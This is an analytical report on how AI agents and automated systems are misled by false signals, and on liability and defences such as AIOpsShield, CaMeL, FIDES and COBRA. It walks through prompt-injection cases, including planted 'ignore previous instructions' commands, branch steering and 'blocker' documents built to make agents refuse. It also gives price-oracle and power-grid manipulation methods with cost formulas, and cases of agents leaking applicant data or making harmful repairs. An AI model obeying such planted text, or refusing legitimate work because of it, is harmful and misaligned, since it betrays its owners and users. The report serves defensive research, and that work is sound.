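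Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a similar view. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He said that companies had sometimes blamed an AI system for escaping their control when its audit trail proved that it had followed instructions. Ferguson plans to rely on the FTC's existing powers and suggested that its powers to act against firms that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers, though Brinsa notes that none of this is law yet.

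Ferguson's point is harder to apply when a stranger supplied the false information. An agent that runs a command from a fake Sentry report is following instructions that came partly from the attacker. The audit trail would show the developer's request to fix some errors, the false report and the command, but it would not by itself settle which company should have prevented the result.

Brinsa suggests separating the developer, who sets the agent's instructions and safeguards, from the deployer, who supplies its credentials and limits, and the user, who makes the request. An investigator would then ask what each knew and could reasonably have prevented. Cline would do badly on this test because it let a triage agent that read text from the public run commands, and Khan had warned it more than five weeks before the intruder published the unauthorised version.

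Recovering money from an agent's maker is difficult. Software contracts commonly limit what a customer can claim, and US product liability law generally does not cover purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not let a maker escape liability for a defect just because an outsider exploited it. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it would not help a shop whose agent sold goods too cheaply. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for developers of AI models.

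The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that courts treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards such as reasonable care. Courts would then not have to ask what a model meant to do. If a false signal misled an agent, they would ask whether a reasonable company would have let it act on something a stranger could write. Published research on these attacks makes it increasingly hard to argue that nobody could have known.

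Ferguson's earlier position suggests some limits on makers' liability. As an FTC commissioner in 2024, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that a company is not liable merely because others could misuse its product, but may be if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use it to break the law. When the maker's own customer is the victim, what the maker promised about the agent's safety may matter more. In the same dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do.

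The supplier of the signal may have the best defences. A marketplace that carries a fake listing can invoke Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability as the publisher of their users' posts. Sentry could say that it never promised customers that every error report was genuine. A customer could answer that Sentry's own connector delivered the report to the agent without marking which text came from a stranger, and that Sentry knew of the problem after 3 June 2026. Much may depend on the supplier's warnings. The company that supplied Nostra's price oracle says it warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk. If it did, Nostra would have trouble blaming the company for the loss.

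## How can a signal be checked before an agent acts on it?

Checking a signal before an agent acts on it makes sense because the owner of a deceived agent may never recover the money it loses. A check can show who sent a value, which parts of it a stranger wrote, whether it fits recent values, or whether other sources agree. Each check makes some attacks harder, but a false signal can pass any of them.

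### Signatures and provenance

A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes signing the telemetry that repair agents read. Each program that sends telemetry gives each record a number, groups the records into batches and signs each batch. Each batch also contains a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters that previous batch. A collector stores a new batch only if its signature is valid and it follows the last one. The collector also keeps a signed note of the latest batch in a separate place, so that nobody can delete the newest records unnoticed. Before the agent reads anything, another program repeats these checks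 and reports whether the records are complete.

He and Yu tampered with stored records in 500 trials, and the system detected every change. Signed records can also show that nothing is missing, whereas an ordinary log may contain no errors either because nothing went wrong or because records were lost. When the researchers asked about healthy services, agents with conventional telemetry wrongly reported faults 26.7 per cent of the time, while agents with signed records made no such mistakes in 60 questions.

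Signing takes about a quarter of a microsecond per record and adds less than one byte. Installing the new software across a company's systems and protecting the keys is probably the greater burden. The guarantee does not cover a stolen key, a machine an attacker has taken over, or an event no program reported.

Signing also does little against an outsider who uses permitted channels. The social network's server would have signed the log line containing the attackers' sentence, because it had received that username. An exchange can sign a price that one buyer has just quadrupled.

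He and Yu do report that their system stopped planted commands, but a different part of the design was responsible. That part keeps free text, such as error messages, out of the main record and gives the agent only a reference to it. They planted 50 commands in web requests and error messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 39 of them in plain logs, 31 in structured logs and none in the new format. In 48 of the 50 trials with the new format, the agent never opened the text. In the other two, it saw the text labeled as untrusted.

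Two trials are too few to show that the label works. The planted texts were also commands like "ignore previous instructions" rather than false diagnoses, and repair agents had already resisted such commands in the AIOpsDoom study.

A signature covers a whole record, but an agent also needs to know which words inside the record came from a stranger. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests comparing each field of a tool's response with its expected format. For example, a field meant for "true" or "false" should not contain a sentence. This check takes almost no resources, but it does not help with names and comments, where nearly any text is valid. Fuller provenance takes more storage. Because logging full content is resource-intensive for telemetry, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends storing identifiers, hashes and labels that point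 to the content.

### How AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to find text written by outsiders in telemetry and hide it from the agent. Most of this work happens before the agent is in use.

The tool first lists every page, form and other public input of the site, and the owner can add any that it missed. It then sends a distinctive marker string through each input, just as AIOpsDoom sends an attacker's text. Finally, it searches all the site's logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including versions with different capitalization or a common encoding, to find the places where an outsider can insert text.

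A language model then writes a template for each kind of entry that contained the marker. The template is a pattern that recognises the entry and separates its fields, such as the time, error code and username. It must also work on text from real attackers, so the tool replaces the marker with five random strings containing varied punctuation, and the model has to write one pattern that matches all five. Software tests the pattern and sends it back to the model if it fails. The model sees no text from outsiders during this process, so an attacker can't influence the templates.

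When the agent later asks for telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces the fields supplied by outsiders with neutral names. For example, a username that contains a false diagnosis becomes "User#12". The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one user caused 40 failures. Human operators can read the original entry.

The set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded.

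They also tested whether agents need the text that AIOpsShield removes. With no attacker, an agent attempted 12 tasks from AIOpsLab three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This test was not very demanding. The agent failed five of the tasks every time even without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not reveal any harm from it. There were also only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and an agent can diagnose both without knowing what visitors typed. A program that crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe would be a harder test, because AIOpsShield would hide the apostrophe.

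The attackers in the repeated test did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who did adapt would need to find an input that the set-up had missed or an entry that the templates failed to match. The owner has an advantage in finding these gaps because they can read the site's source code, which an attacker often can't. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a human check the templates, and they acknowledge that some telemetry may have too little structure for any template. The owner would presumably have to repeat the set-up after software updates, since a new version may log new things.

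AIOpsShield does not change the number of failed requests, so an attacker can still set off an alert and start the agent. It also does not protect against someone who gets a malicious tool installed in the agent.

### Where the stranger's text is the task

In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini give three reasons why this method suits telemetry. An application produces a limited set of entries, which its owner can list in advance. The entries have a predictable structure, so software can separate text written by outsiders from the rest. And the agent can usually do its job without that text.

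The third reason doesn't hold for many other agents. If a filter changed a customer's complaint to "Complaint#12", a support agent would have nothing to answer. A coding agent can't fix a bug without reading the report, and an agent that summarises product reviews needs the reviews. Pasquini and colleagues make the same point about agents that answer questions from web pages.

An owner could still hide some of the fields in these cases. For example, a support agent probably doesn't need the customer's browser identification, where attackers have hidden text. But the complaint would still reach the agent, and an attacker could put the false information there.

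### Averaging a price over time

A manipulated price contains no text to remove, so a lender has to judge whether the number is reasonable. One way is to use the average price over a period, known as the time-weighted average price. A program on a blockchain can calculate this cheaply by keeping a running total of the price multiplied by the time it lasted. If the total was *C*₀ at time *t*₀ and is *C*₁ at time *t*₁, the average, as *ACon²* (2022) gives it, is:

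(*C*₁ − *C*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

In the earlier example of a manipulated pool, an attacker spent 1,000,000 dollars on 500 tokens, raised the price from 1,000 to 4,000 dollars and borrowed 1,500,000. The lender could instead average the price over 30 blocks, the groups of transactions that a blockchain adds one after another. If the price is 4,000 dollars in one block and 1,000 in the other 29, the average is 1,100. The 500 tokens then count as 550,000 dollars of collateral, and the lender, which lends 75 per cent of the collateral's value, would lend 412,500. The attacker has spent 1,000,000 and would lose 587,500 by keeping the loan and giving up the tokens.

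In the usual design, only the price at the end of each block counts towards the average. A flash loan doesn't help the attacker, because it has to be repaid before the block ends. To profit with the same 500 tokens, the attacker would need to keep the price at 4,000 for 17 of the 30 blocks while other traders sold into the pool.

An attacker took about 7.8 million dollars from Warp Finance, a lender on Ethereum, in December 2020. According to *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026), Warp Finance used the current price from a single Uniswap pool, regardless of how much money the pool held.

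The average reacts slowly to real price changes, which can also cost the lender money. If the token's true price halves to 500 dollars, the 30-block average is still 833 dollars ten blocks later, and the lender offers 625 dollars against a token that anyone can buy for 500. For the first 20 blocks after the drop, people can profit by buying tokens, borrowing against them and never repaying, without manipulating anything. A longer window makes manipulation more expensive but prolongs this period.

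*ACon²* attributes an attack on the lender Inverse Finance mainly to an averaging window that was too short. It also cites research showing that even an average over a long window may be cheaper to manipulate than it seems, because an attacker can collude with miners, who decide which transactions go into a block. *Ormer* (2024) notes that recent studies found time averages less resistant to manipulation than expected.

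One reason is that a single extreme value can move a mean by any amount. In the example, an attacker who raised the price about 1,550-fold for a single block would make a profit despite the averaging. That would take over 38 million dollars in a pool that held 1,000,000, but only about 384,000 in a pool that held 10,000. A lender could reject any price that had moved too far since the last one. The *Lifecycle-Oriented* paper describes a February 2022 attack, worth about 3.8 million dollars, on a program that lacked such a check. The program also let anyone trigger a price update, so the attacker could distort the price and then immediately have the program record it.

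### The median of several sources

An agent can also take prices from several sources and use the median, the middle value when they are in order. If three exchanges quote 1,000, 1,000 and 4,000 dollars, the mean is 2,000 but the median is 1,000. An attacker has to move more than one of the three prices to change the median.

The protection depends on what it costs to move each source. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, calculate this for constant-product pools. They define the cost as the amount the attacker loses on the trades, valuing the tokens at their true price. For a pool that holds *Y* dollars, multiplying the price by *r* costs:

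*Y* × (√*r* + 1/√*r* − 2)

With 1,000,000 dollars in the pool and a fourfold rise, this is 500,000 dollars, the attacker's loss on the tokens in the earlier example.

Suppose a lender uses five pools, two that hold 1,000,000 dollars each and three that hold 10,000 each. If every pool counts equally, an attacker can quadruple the median by spending 15,000 dollars to move the prices in the three small pools. If each pool counts in proportion to the money in it, the attacker has to move the prices in one large pool and two small ones, which costs 510,000 dollars. Müller and colleagues prove that weighting by the money in each pool gives a median the best possible protection in this sense, whatever the size of the distortion.

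A weighted mean of pool prices can be harder to move by a small amount than a median, because every pool contributes to it, but it is more vulnerable to large distortions. Once an attacker has tripled the price in a pool, each further increase costs less than the one before, so it can be profitable to raise the mean by pushing one pool to an extreme price.

These figures assume that the pools move independently. In practice, traders buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which brings the prices back together. If they did this instantly and at no cost, the attacker would have to move all five pools, which would cost $1,015,000. The mean and the median would then be equal, and Müller and colleagues find that the choice between them would make no difference.

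Taking a median doesn't protect an agent when all the sources rely on the same origin. If five price services read the same 10,000-dollar pool, an attacker can quadruple all five prices the lender receives for 5,000 dollars. Similarly, a trading agent that waited for three websites to confirm the false report of explosions at the White House would have gained nothing if all three were repeating the tweet.

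There may also be no independent sources. *ACon²* points out that the operators who provide data to Chainlink have little incentive to supply prices for minor coins, and that Chainlink had no price for the coin in the Inverse Finance attack. The coins that are easiest to manipulate therefore often have the fewest price sources for a lender to use.

Some lenders go further and ignore any quote that is far from the others. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) warns that the lender may then miss a real, sudden change. When a price crashes, the first exchange to show the drop looks faulty until the others follow.

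### False readings that agree

Electricity companies use the physics of the grid to check signals against each other more strictly. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a junction and leave on two lines, 60 on one and 40 on the other. If a faulty meter shows 80 on the first line, the readings no longer add up, and the control centre can tell that something is wrong. But an attacker who changes that line's reading to 80 can avoid detection by this check by also changing the incoming reading to 120, so that the readings still add up.

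Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this trick works in general. In the simplified model they used, the readings *z* are:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* is the true state of the grid, *H* is a table of numbers that describes how the state determines each reading, and *e* is measurement error. The control centre calculates *x̂*, the state that best fits the readings. It suspects bad data if the part of the readings that this estimate doesn't explain, *z* − *Hx̂*, is too large.

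An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the unexplained part is:

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The attack can make the estimate wrong by any amount without changing the test result. In the junction example, *c* adds 20 megawatts to the first line and nothing to the second, so *a* adds 20 megawatts to the readings on both the first line's meter and the incoming line's meter.

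This attacker must control meters or alter their readings on the way to the control centre, so the attack requires a break-in, unlike planting a log entry. The attacker must also know *H*. Companies usually keep it secret, but Liu and colleagues mention a commercial map that shows every power plant and major substation in North America.

An attacker may need to control only a few meters to avoid detection. With *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, control of any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is always enough, so any two of the three at the junction would do. An attacker who chooses the meters well may need fewer. In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually needed only 10 to put a chosen error into a chosen quantity, and four were enough at the weakest point. In simulations where the attacker controlled a random 30 per cent of the meters, some undetectable attack was possible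 about 60 per cent of the time.

A consistency check works only if the attacker can't change all the related signals together. It may be a serious obstacle for an outsider who can write to one field but can't influence the others.

### Cross-checking telemetry

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes a similar check for repair agents. Software would measure how far the metrics, traces and logs differ in what they indicate about an incident. The owner would use clean data to set a limit on this difference beforehand. Above that limit, the agent would have to look for more evidence or would lose some of its freedom to act. The paper does not treat agreement as proof, since related sensors "may agree and still be wrong".

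The attack on the social network would probably have passed this check, because the failed requests were real and would have appeared in all three, and only the explanation for them was false.

A more useful check would test the explanation itself. The same paper recommends treating tickets and similar documents as leads, which the agent must confirm with independent evidence before it proposes a change. On the social network, the agent could have checked whether ordinary visitors were still getting their pages. If they were, an outdated web server would have been an unlikely cause. Such checks take extra time and queries during what may be a real emergency, and somebody has to decide what evidence is enough.

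*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes an intrusion-response system that must complete required evidence-gathering steps before it takes a disruptive action, such as cutting off a machine. The system learns from past telemetry which events cause which others, and uses this to decide which steps may follow one another. One program proposes responses and a second, more cautious one challenges them. If they disagree too much, a human decides.

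On a public dataset of network traffic, the system raised false alarms in 1.8 per cent of cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three earlier systems. It still detected 96.1 per cent of the attacks. The test used recorded traffic, so it doesn't show how the system would fare against an attacker who knew what evidence the system required and tried to fake it. As at the junction, the attacker would have to fake several related signals, which is harder than planting one sentence but not impossible.

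### Using a check to stop an agent

A check that stops an agent from acting on suspicious signals also lets an attacker stop the agent by making a signal look suspicious. This can take much less effort than deceiving the agent.

Suppose a lender suspends all its operations whenever two price sources differ by 10 per cent or more, and one of them is a pool that holds 10,000 dollars. An attacker can buy about 490 dollars' worth of tokens to raise the pool's price by 10 per cent, at a cost of about 23 dollars before fees, according to Müller and colleagues' formula. The lender then can't sell the collateral of borrowers whose loans have become unsafe. A borrower about to lose their collateral might pay 23 dollars for a delay, and pay again each time other traders bring the price back.

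Agents that read text have the same weakness. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes "blocker" documents, which an attacker plants for an agent to find so that it refuses to continue. Repeated refusals can delay a repair or halt the response to an incident. An intruder could also plant an obvious injection among the records of a real break-in, hoping the agent will dismiss them all as untrustworthy. Signed telemetry doesn't remove the problem, because an attacker who can make some records go missing can make the rest count as incomplete.

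Zhang and colleagues warn that a defensive system may respond to ambiguous telemetry by shutting down the services it is supposed to protect. An attacker who wants a site offline may only need to give the site's security agent false signs of an attack.

An owner should therefore test a check on genuine signals as well as false ones. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* suggests scoring an agent by how often it stops when it has too little evidence, minus how often it stops when it has enough. An agent that stopped in 42 of 50 cases with too little evidence and 6 of 50 with enough would score 0.72. An agent that always or never stopped would score zero. The test cases should include attempts to make the agent refuse, since an agent that responds sensibly to ordinary gaps in its evidence might still give up when it encounters a blocker document.

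The paper also recommends limiting how often an agent may refuse, and giving it other sources and a safe reduced mode to fall back on. When a check fails, the agent's response should depend on whether acting on a false signal or delaying on a real one would do more harm. A shop loses little if its agent waits an hour before matching a suspicious price, but if an intruder is copying a company's customer records, an hour's delay may let the intruder finish.

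## How can an agent's authority be limited so that a false signal does little harm?

Some false signals will pass every check, so an owner also has to limit what the agent can do in response to one. The usual principle is that a low-trust input should not trigger a high-stakes action. For example, a stranger's web page might reasonably lead a shop's agent to take one euro off a price, but it should not lead a repair agent to install software from a source its owner doesn't know.

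### Two old models of integrity

Kenneth Biba proposed an early version of this principle in 1977, giving every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Young notes in *Modeling Integrity* that only one of Biba's three policies, strict integrity, had much influence. Under this policy, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. A program that changes bank balances could not read a visitor's comment at all. Windows Vista later applied the rule about writing by running Internet Explorer at a low level, so that an attacker who took over the browser still could not change system files.

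Biba's low-water-mark policy is more relaxed. A program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. If a program at level *p* reads data at level *d*, its new level is:

min(*p*, *d*)

After reading the comment, the banking program could carry on working but could no longer change a balance.

A level shows how far the owner trusts a source, but a trusted source can still be wrong. In 1987, Clark and Wilson argued that levels alone could not describe the integrity businesses need. A business mainly wants its records to match the world, so that the stock listed in the computer is actually in the warehouse. In their model, staff can change important data only through approved procedures, and a procedure that takes in outside data must either turn it into a valid record or reject it. The model also divides sensitive jobs between people. *Commercial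 Security* gives the example of a company that does not let one person both enter new stock and check it out, since that person could hide a theft by adjusting both entries.

Recent defences for AI agents use integrity levels similar to Biba's to control what may prompt an action, and procedures similar to Clark and Wilson's to control what form the action can take.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

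Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed Google DeepMind's CaMeL design after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on the problem.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. In CaMeL, one language model, the planner, receives only this request, so in Biba's terms it follows strict integrity. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to the colleague. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Other software runs the program, tracks the sources of each value, and can check a policy before each tool call. A sentence hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step, because the planner finished the program before anything opened the notes.

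CaMeL's design makes planning harder, because the planner has to write code that handles a tool's response without having seen one. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, point out that CaMeL also forbids the planner to look at the results and try again, which lowers its success rate. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on multi-step professional tasks with no policies switched on. It lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, apparently because better planners are more able to write code for responses they haven't seen.

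CaMeL completes fewer tasks when it enforces security policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Without policies, it completed 67 per cent of the tasks with one model and 71 per cent with another. With policies, it completed 37.5 per cent with either model, close to the 36.5 per cent that Choi and colleagues found for CaMeL's strict version. How closely CaMeL's task performance matches that of unprotected agents therefore depends a good deal on the model and the policies, though *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the two as comparable.

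The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only 5 of 622 attacks had succeeded without them. That benefit seems too small to justify losing nearly half of an agent's usefulness. However, the benchmark's attacks are mostly planted commands, which separating the two models already stops, so the policies seem more worthwhile for an owner who expects false data.

### FIDES: losing authority by reading

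*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets an agent's planner read outside data but reduces the planner's authority when it does. FIDES gives all data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture counts as untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a separate model summarise it. It can also open the variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted. FIDES checks the labels before any consequential action, such as a payment. This is close to Biba's low-water-mark policy, except that the planner can keep its integrity level by leaving the variable closed.

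On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let through 21 with its label checks off and none with them on. Adding the same checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but that agent then completed far fewer tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed with no attacker present.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
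|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Travel is the exception because the rules allowed most travel tools to run on untrusted data. The ordinary agent therefore lost no travel tasks to the checks, while FIDES lost some because GPT-4o mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Both models are old now, and current ones would probably do better.

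A better model would not recover all the lost tasks, though, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the labels are meant to prevent.

FIDES began as a research project. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026.

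### A false value from a source that is allowed to decide

Labels record where a value came from, so a false value passes if it comes from a source the owner has marked as trusted.

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change the account's password if it found a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues had labelled a field untrusted only if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the transaction's subject line was untrusted but its amount and date were trusted. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without opening the subject line. No attacker was involved, and the agent broke no rule. But anyone who pays money into an account chooses the amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger a password change with an odd payment. An owner would do better to label each field by who can write to it than by which attacks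 have used it so far.

FIDES can also let the planner see a yes-or-no answer taken from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Costa and colleagues reason that such a short answer is unlikely to carry an injection. That is reasonable, but a "yes" is still enough to trigger an action the agent was built to take, such as a pricing agent changing a price, and that action may be what the attacker wants.

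Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call a version of this problem "branch steering". They adapted CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it must write alternatives in advance, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can draw a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent will click on the advertisement without departing from its plan.

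*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports 74 attacks on this version of CaMeL, which has no policies. Of these, 65 succeeded, compared with 67 against an ordinary agent. The researchers' own system, COBRA, sets limits on each branch of the plan before the agent sees a page. These limits restrict which sites the agent may contact on that branch and, where a description of the site is available, which operations it may carry out and with what values. None of 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded, and it kept 97 per cent of the CaMeL version's success on ordinary tasks.

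However, COBRA does not check whether the condition that selected a branch is true, or count how often the agent repeats a permitted operation. A similar system around the pricing agent would confirm that 80 euros was within the permitted range and allow the price cut.

Garby and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own agent. Its planner can "endorse" some untrusted outside data, which means declaring in advance that the agent may act on it. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. Labels could have prevented this only by forbidding the agent to make payments based on any such file. Garby and colleagues found similar failures in the published results of other systems, and suggest that these cases mark the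 "semantic limit of information-flow defences".

### Where labels get lost

A label protects an agent only as long as the software keeps it attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three cooperating agents CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted command. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both correctly treated its contents as untrusted. But the coordinator then put the summary into the sentence that told the third agent what to do. The third agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. A new version fixed this by sending instructions and data separately.

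The same thing can happen inside a single agent. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of agents that condense their memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and memory system tested, the agent kept a claim but dropped the restrictions on how it could use it. Storing a label with each memory stopped the unauthorised actions that followed.

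### A short list of permitted actions

Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* suggests assuming that an attacker can get an agent to do anything its user can. An owner who makes that assumption will want to limit what the agent can do.

The security system that Koutidis and colleagues presented in 2026 lets its language model request only six actions: block a network address, stop a program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script the owner has prepared. The model names the action and the target but never writes the command. A separate program looks up the action in the list, checks that the target has the right form, and fills in a ready-made command. It then scans the finished command for forbidden programs and suspicious characters. The system also limits how many actions it takes in one cycle and makes the agent wait before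 repeating a response against the same target. This design is much like Clark and Wilson's approved procedures.

The researchers tested it with 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. When the attacker was guessing passwords, the model proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times, correctly each time, even when one of the alerts contained a planted command. When the attack opened a remote connection, the model correctly chose to stop a program but took the target from the wrong field. The researchers say the check on targets would have rejected this proposal. In the last attack, an intruder was using somebody's real account. The model should have disabled the account, but four times it proposed blocking the intruder's address instead.

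The list limited that last mistake to an action the owner had already accepted, although the intruder could have come back from another address. All 41 proposals were waiting for human approval and none ran, so the test is better evidence of what the model would propose than of what the system would do without human approval.

This list includes none of the harmful repairs from the AIOpsDoom trials, so the model cannot add a software source, downgrade a program or weaken a setting. It also can't make such changes when a real fault requires them. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that installing updates or undoing a configuration change would need a longer list or a human's approval.

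An attacker can also still influence which action the model picks and the target it picks. The check confirms only that a network address has the right format, so the address of the company's payment provider would pass. An owner would need a second list, of targets the agent must never touch. "Delete a file" is also the same authority that Bar and Cohen exploited to attack databases by planting a malware signature. If the antivirus program had only been able to quarantine files, the attack would still have caused an outage, but the owner could have restored the customer records.

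### Capping the pricing agent

A cap limits the harm a permitted action can do when the signal behind it is false. In the invented shop, a limit of 5 units per buyer would hold the attacker's gain to 75 euros. The fake listing costs 80 euros, so the attacker would lose money.

But the shop can count only accounts, and one person can open many. If an attacker has *n* accounts and each costs *a* euros to set up, the profit is:

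75*n* − 80 − *an*

If accounts are free, a second account turns the 5-euro loss into a 70-euro profit. With 40 accounts, the attacker can buy all 200 units and make 2,920 euros, the same profit as without the cap. Even if each account cost 70 euros, which few shops could impose on new customers, the attacker would make 120 euros with those 40 accounts.

A limit on total sales does not depend on who is buying. If the agent may sell only five units at 80 euros before a human looks at the rival's listing, an attacker with 40 accounts can buy no more than an attacker with one, and the shop gives away at most 100 euros. The limit has to apply to each listing, not each day. If it reset at midnight and the fake listing stayed up for two days, the attacker would gain 150 euros for an outlay of 80. The attacker can also buy all five units in the first minute, leaving genuine customers to pay full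 price.

The owner could instead limit the size of the discount. If the agent can't go below 95 euros on its own, an attacker who resells at 95 makes nothing, however many accounts they have. But the shop then loses some customers to rivals who really do charge 80.

A lender can also cap the total it lends against one asset. If Tectonic had set that cap at 50,000 dollars for its own thinly traded token, an attacker could have borrowed no more than that against it, however high they pushed the price. A cap on each borrower would have been nearly useless, since anyone can open another account on a blockchain.

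### Waiting, undoing and expiring

Delays work best against false signals that last only a short time. AP denied the false report of explosions at the White House about five minutes after the hackers posted it, so a trading agent that waited ten minutes would have seen the denial before trading, but it would have been ten minutes late on every true headline. A delay helps less against the fake shop listing than against a propped-up market price, because the attacker can leave the listing up at no extra cost.

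Screening a signal takes time too. Koutidis and colleagues put a filter around their model, which raised the share of hostile log lines caught from 25 to 94.5 per cent, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless lines, but also raised the median time per call from 0.3 to 14 seconds. That delay hardly matters when a human will take several minutes to approve the response, but it would be intolerable at every login.

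Making an action reversible limits lasting damage if the owner notices in time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which agents made fewer irreversible mistakes when software held their external actions for validation. In another study, saved copies of files and running programs restored a machine after rewinding only the agent's conversation had failed. The owner of the social network could have restored the web server from a saved copy after the bad upgrade. But restoring the server would not have protected any passwords that the malicious software had already sent out.

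Data left over from an agent's abandoned attempt may also need to be cleared. The same paper describes a test in which such data stayed on the server that ran the model. It changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text was no longer in the agent's conversation.

Permissions that expire limit how long an attacker can use them. The unauthorised version of Cline's software appeared eight days after the company removed its triage agent. If Cline's publishing tokens had lasted only an hour, any token stolen through the agent would have expired by then. Expiry would not help the shop, where the attacker uses the agent's authority within minutes of triggering the agent.

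An approval can also expire after a number of uses. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording how many times an agent has acted on each approval, so that permission for one upgrade does not become permission for ten. By contrast, GAAP, a system by Stanley and colleagues that protects users' private data, records which data a user has agreed to share with whom and does not prompt them again. This spares the user repeated questions, but it also creates the kind of open-ended permission Bucci warned about, which lasts until the user changes it.

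### What to ask a human

Human approval is most useful for rare actions that would be hard or impossible to undo. It is less useful when the agent has accepted a false account and repeats it in the approval request, as the repair agents did when they gave persuasive but false diagnoses.

An agent may do better to ask the human for a fact. COBRA does this when it needs an important value that neither the user nor a permitted source has supplied. If a user asks it to send an order to the saved delivery address, it asks the user what the address is. An attacker who has altered the saved record gains nothing, because the user answers from memory. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks. When the simulated user supplied the missing value, none of the attacks using altered records succeeded, and with genuine records the agent completed 10 of the 11 tasks.

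When the user told COBRA to use the record on file instead, it stopped every time without completing the task, even when the record was genuine. This approach is safe, but it helps only if the user knows the answer, and the owner of a repair agent probably doesn't know why the web server is failing.

### What official guidance asks for

The guidance published in late 2025 and early 2026 broadly agrees that owners should give agents little authority, but differs on how much to rely on people and whether to use an agent at all.

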